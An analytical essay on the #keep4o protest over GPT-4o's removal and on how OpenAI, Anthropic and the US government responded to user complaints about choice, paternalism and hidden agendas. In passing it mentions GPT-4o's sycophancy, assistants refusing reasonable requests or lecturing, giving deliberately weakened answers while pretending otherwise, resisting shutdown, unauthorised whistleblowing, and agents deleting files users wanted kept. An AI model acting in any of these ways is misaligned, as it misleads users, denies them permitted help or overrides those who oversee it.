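When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o for most ChatGPT users without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes complaints on Reddit from people who had lost a way of working, people who suspected that ChatGPT was now sending their questions to cheaper, weaker models, and people who were grieving for a companion.

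Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected the 1,482 public English-language posts that 381 accounts made on X with the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 13% of the posts described relying on GPT-4o for work or other practical purposes, and about 27% described an emotional attachment to it. One user, who called the model Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

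To explain why private losses turned into a campaign, Lai draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 argument that dissatisfied customers can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Complaining makes more sense when leaving is hard. A user who believes that Rui exists only inside OpenAI's product can't take him to Gemini, so the only option left is to protest. Few of the posts mentioned moving to another service, but people who had cancelled their subscriptions had little reason to post under a hashtag about keeping the model, so the sample probably under-represents exit.

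The other idea is reactance, which the psychologist Jack Brehm described in 1966. When people feel that someone is taking away a freedom, they want it back, and they resist more when the restriction is obvious. For example, a diner who would happily have ordered the fish may resent being told she has to order it.

If reactance was at work, people who felt forced to switch should have been more likely to demand their rights. To check this, Lai used software that looked for set phrases and scored each post from 0 to 3 for lost choice:

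- 0 for no mention of it;
- 1 for a sudden change, as in "without warning";
- 2 for an explicit loss, as in "can't choose";
- 3 for coercion, as in "forced".

The software also flagged rights-based protest, which used words such as "democracy" and "user control", and relational protest, which used words such as "grief" and "betrayal". The table shows how common each kind was. The ratios compare posts that mentioned lost choice with the rest, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

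| Comparison | Rights-based protest | Relational protest |
|---|---|---|
| Any loss of choice (1 to 3), against none | 27.7% against 14.9%; ratio 1.85 (1.28 to 2.68) | 19.3% against 13.4%; ratio 1.44 (0.91 to 2.28) |
| Explicit or coercive wording (2 or 3), against the rest | 30.6% against 14.9%; ratio 2.05 (1.42 to 2.97) | 15.3% against 13.6%; ratio 1.12 (0.64 to 1.96) |

A ratio of 1 would mean no association. Talk of rights was clearly more common in posts about lost choice. For relational protest, the results are compatible with no association but also with a fairly strong one, so Lai goes a little too far in concluding that lost choice contributed to rights claims in particular.

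The result for explicit or coercive wording comes entirely from the posts about coercion, which scored 3. Of those 31 posts, 16 (52%) made rights claims. The rate among the 41 posts that scored 2 was 14.6%, about the same as among posts that made little or no mention of choice. This fits reactance, but 31 posts is a very small sample, and Lai treats the pattern as suggestive.

These data are correlational. Being forced to switch may have led people to think about their rights, or people who already thought in terms of rights may have been quicker to write "forced". The two measures may also overlap, since "removed without consent" is a sample phrase for coercion and "consent" is a sample phrase for rights. The software also found only about a tenth of the posts in which human readers saw a loss of choice.

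The posts came from committed protesters. Ten accounts wrote 28% of the posts, and one account wrote 79 posts. Posts by the same person aren't independent evidence, so the true margins of error are probably wider than the published ones. The study also can't show how many ChatGPT users cared about the change.

Campaigners have overstated the study's findings. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) calls the uprising "mathematically predictable" and claims that a user whose agency is violated is twice as likely to join it. But every post in the study came from the protest, so the ratio can't show what makes people join. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* also calls the loss of choice the "decisive trigger", though it repeats the warning about the small sample.

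The posts show people moving from a belief about motive to a demand. One user complained of paternalism, comparing OpenAI to "a tyrant parent yanking the plate away". Another wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to", asking for a choice of models rather than a model that never refuses.

### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

Within days, OpenAI agreed to bring back GPT-4o, according to Platformer. Sam Altman called the model's sudden removal "a mistake." He also promised paying users more GPT-5 reasoning requests, up to 3,000 a week, and said ChatGPT would start showing which model was answering.

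Bringing GPT-4o back answered the complaint about lost choice. Showing the model's name would only give users information, but those who suspect hidden cost-cutting need that information. The safety router that appeared the following month undid some of this by switching models without notice.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after announcing the decision on 29 January. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model. The #keep4o movement objected that the percentage was based on about 800 million users, most of whom had free accounts and could not select GPT-4o. The objection has merit. 0.1% of 800 million is 800,000 people, and if one user in 20 paid for ChatGPT, about 2% of subscribers were choosing the model. That is still a small minority, but 20 times the share OpenAI quoted.

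The protesters also had a reasonable complaint about notice. By their account, Altman had promised "plenty of advance notice" before any future retirement, but subscribers got 15 days. Developers got about eleven weeks, having learned in November that a version of GPT-4o would leave the API in mid-February. Platformer had argued in August that people need at least several months to switch models.

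Their theory about the motive is much weaker. The press release points out that the announcement came a day after Senator Elizabeth Warren asked OpenAI for financial records, and that her deadline was also 13 February. It presents the retirement as part of a scheme to keep subscribers paying over the holidays while hiding the company's losses. But by the movement's own timeline, OpenAI had set the February date for developers two months before Warren wrote, so the matching dates could easily be a coincidence.

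The movement demanded continued access to GPT-4o, a public apology and the release of the model's weights (without its image and audio abilities), and threatened a "Global Cancellation Strike" if OpenAI refused. It also called for a "Safety Waiver". In Hirschman's terms, the protesters were using the threat of exit to strengthen their voice, but this did not keep the model available.

The demand for the weights makes some sense, because only the original weights would preserve GPT-4o's character. An OpenAI developer quoted by The Decoder explained that chance affects a model's personality in every training run, so the company couldn't recreate that character even if it wanted to. But anyone running the weights at home could also leave out OpenAI's router and filters. The movement did want the model to stay "uncensored", so its demand goes beyond choice and comes close to asking for obedience.

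### Adult mode and age checks

OpenAI has given the most direct company response to the complaint about paternalism. In October 2025 Altman promised to "treat adult users like adults" and to allow erotica for age-verified adults. When people criticised the plan, he answered that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*).

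The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's adult mode twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. Critics feared that it would encourage unhealthy attachments and expose minors to sexual material, according to the Financial Times, as quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports from Brazil that in September there was still no launch date and the old restrictions still applied.

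So the promise raised expectations without changing what ChatGPT would do. The #keep4o movement calls it a "honeypot", meant to stop people cancelling before the end of the year. It may well have had that effect. But two delays and a revolt among OpenAI's staff and investors suggest a plan that failed more than one the company never meant to carry out.

OpenAI did go ahead with age checks. Its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026) explains that ChatGPT automatically moves anyone it estimates to be under 18 into a stricter version. IT之家's *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, lists some of the signals the system uses, including the topics a person discusses, what time of day and how often they use ChatGPT, and the age of their account. The system may classify someone as a teenager even if they gave an adult's date of birth. A misclassified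 adult can get the restrictions lifted by sending a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company.

Adults therefore got the age check without the adult mode. Such a system might classify a teacher who asks about homework every afternoon as a pupil, and she would have to prove her age to get back the ChatGPT she had before. The checks changed behaviour, but they mainly address the concerns of people who worry about children. They could also make an adult mode possible later.

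### The companies' rules

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

OpenAI warns in its new Model Spec text that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants is "risking paternalism or worse" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). In OpenAI's example, a user is about to send an angry email that he may regret. The model can point this out, but it should not treat its guess about his later feelings as a decision he has already made. OpenAI criticises overly literal instruction-following in the same passage. It wants a model to use judgment in giving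 advice and leave the decision to the user.

In March 2026, OpenAI published an example about lecturing in which a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. Under the rules, the assistant should help with the plan without first asking the user to justify the business ethically.

Other rules address users' suspicions that an assistant has an agenda. OpenAI had already told its models to avoid "steering users with an agenda". In March it described commitments to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue, and never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages in ChatGPT. The second commitment is one of its "red-line principles", which Mowshowitz reports are unchanged in the October version. Another, according to the OpenAI (2025) edition, is that people should be able to see the important rules behind a model's behaviour and the reasons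 for them. The commitment on objectivity covers only deliberate use of system messages, so a slant that came from training would not break it.

The October version adds a section on human control, which addresses the fear of a machine with its own will. According to Mowshowitz, models must support attempts to oversee, correct or shut them down, and should report any disagreement openly.

Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules with Anthropic's emphasis on character, but the two documents address many of the same complaints. Anthropic tells Claude not to lecture people who haven't asked for moral advice, and not to refuse reasonable requests by citing unlikely harms. If a legal activity endangers only the person asking, Claude should generally lean towards respecting that person's autonomy. Claude must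 not pursue hidden agendas or give Anthropic's interests special weight when advising people.

Under two of Anthropic's rules, Claude doesn't have to obey users, but it should be honest with them about what it isn't doing. It may decline all or part of a task, but it must not give a deliberately weakened answer while pretending it did its best. It should also always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere, an option Hirschman calls "exit".

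The constitution also addresses the fear that Claude might report its users. Anthropic accepts that a model could in principle be right to expose serious wrongdoing without permission. But it doesn't yet trust Claude's judgment enough, so for now it wants Claude to treat unauthorised whistleblowing as essentially ruled out. Critics of Claude Opus 4 had asked for much the same.

It is harder to tell how far these documents have changed what assistants do. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully reflect the October rules. In March OpenAI published tests in which its newer models followed the Spec better than its older ones. OpenAI regards most of the improvement as real, though a little of it comes from judging old models by rules written after they were trained.

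OpenAI also points out that the Spec "describes the model, not the entire product". A model could follow all of its rules on autonomy while a router sends the user's message to another model.

The rules improve explanations more reliably than they improve behaviour. OpenAI argues that a public target helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature", which is what users are trying to work out when they theorise about motive. If ChatGPT demands an ethical defence of a tobacco company, a user can now see from OpenAI's rules that this is a mistake. She still has to trust that the company trains its models on the rules it publishes. Anthropic's postmortems about Claude Code were more useful in this respect, because the company explained the changes that had caused trouble and reversed them.

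### The American order on neutrality

Governments have mostly responded to the belief in a political agenda. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures, a clear reference to the Gemini affair.

The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful, acknowledge uncertainty and are ideologically neutral. Under the neutrality principle, developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Because of this exception, the order is partly a rule about disclosure. A company can show compliance by providing documents such as its system prompt, specifications and test results, and it should not normally have to hand over the model's weights.

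In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, issued guidance on applying the order. Agencies must ask suppliers for basic documentation about a model and for a way to report answers that break the principles. The agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules.

The order does not regulate the chatbots that the public uses, but it may still influence them, since a company might find it cheaper to adjust one model for everyone than to keep a separate version for the government. Documents can't show whether the chatbots' answers have changed, but researchers could test this by asking versions of a model from before and after the order the same political questions. Even then, they would struggle to separate the effect of the order from changes that companies wanted to make anyway.

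The order may also create suspicion. It singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that threatens reliable AI, so a liberal who already thinks technology companies want to please the administration may take any change as proof. A rule that required only disclosure would avoid some of this suspicion, because people on both sides could read the same instructions. But instructions do not always reveal the cause of a slant, as Grok's searches for Musk's opinions showed.

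### Giving way to a mistaken theory

Companies that give users what they ask for may remove a protection. GPT-4o is the clearest case. OpenAI said that GPT-5 was less sycophantic, and in later tests by Keeman and Keeman, GPT-4o was worse at detecting a crisis than the newer models. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o, users regained a choice but also a model with weaker safeguards. The #keep4o movement rejects this description and calls GPT-4o a "cognitive bridge" for disabled and neurodivergent people. In its survey of 604 people, 79% of those who used the model as an accessibility aid said that the safety router made it harder or impossible to use. A campaign's own survey can't show how common this experience was, but it suggests that the safeguard caused problems for some of the people it affected.

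The same danger exists with other beliefs. If a company took all requests for permission as signs of laziness and removed them, its agents might delete files that users wanted to keep. If it let adults waive a biology filter, it would put other people at risk.

Many of these demands are reasonable even when the theory behind them is wrong. A user who believes that the safety router exists to save money may be mistaken, but she still has a good reason to want to know which model is answering her. OpenAI could have shown users every switch between models from the start and kept the router running. People in distress would have had the same protection, and nobody would have had to discover the switches themselves.

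Honesty can also cause harm. A company that publishes exactly what triggers a weapons filter will help people get round it. Giving long notice before retiring a faulty model keeps it in use, and Platformer's proposal makes an exception where there is a risk of catastrophic harm. But a company can tell someone that a filter was triggered without describing how it works.

The reply is less convincing when users ask for choice, because a waiver could remove protection from people in a crisis as well as from those who never needed it.

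Some critics, such as Elgan, want companies to give adults more protection. He notes that the teenage version of ChatGPT must not suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. If this rule also covered adults, ChatGPT could still do ordinary tasks, and the rule might weaken the belief that the machine has a will of its own. But the users who mourned Rui would probably see it as one more decision OpenAI had made for them.
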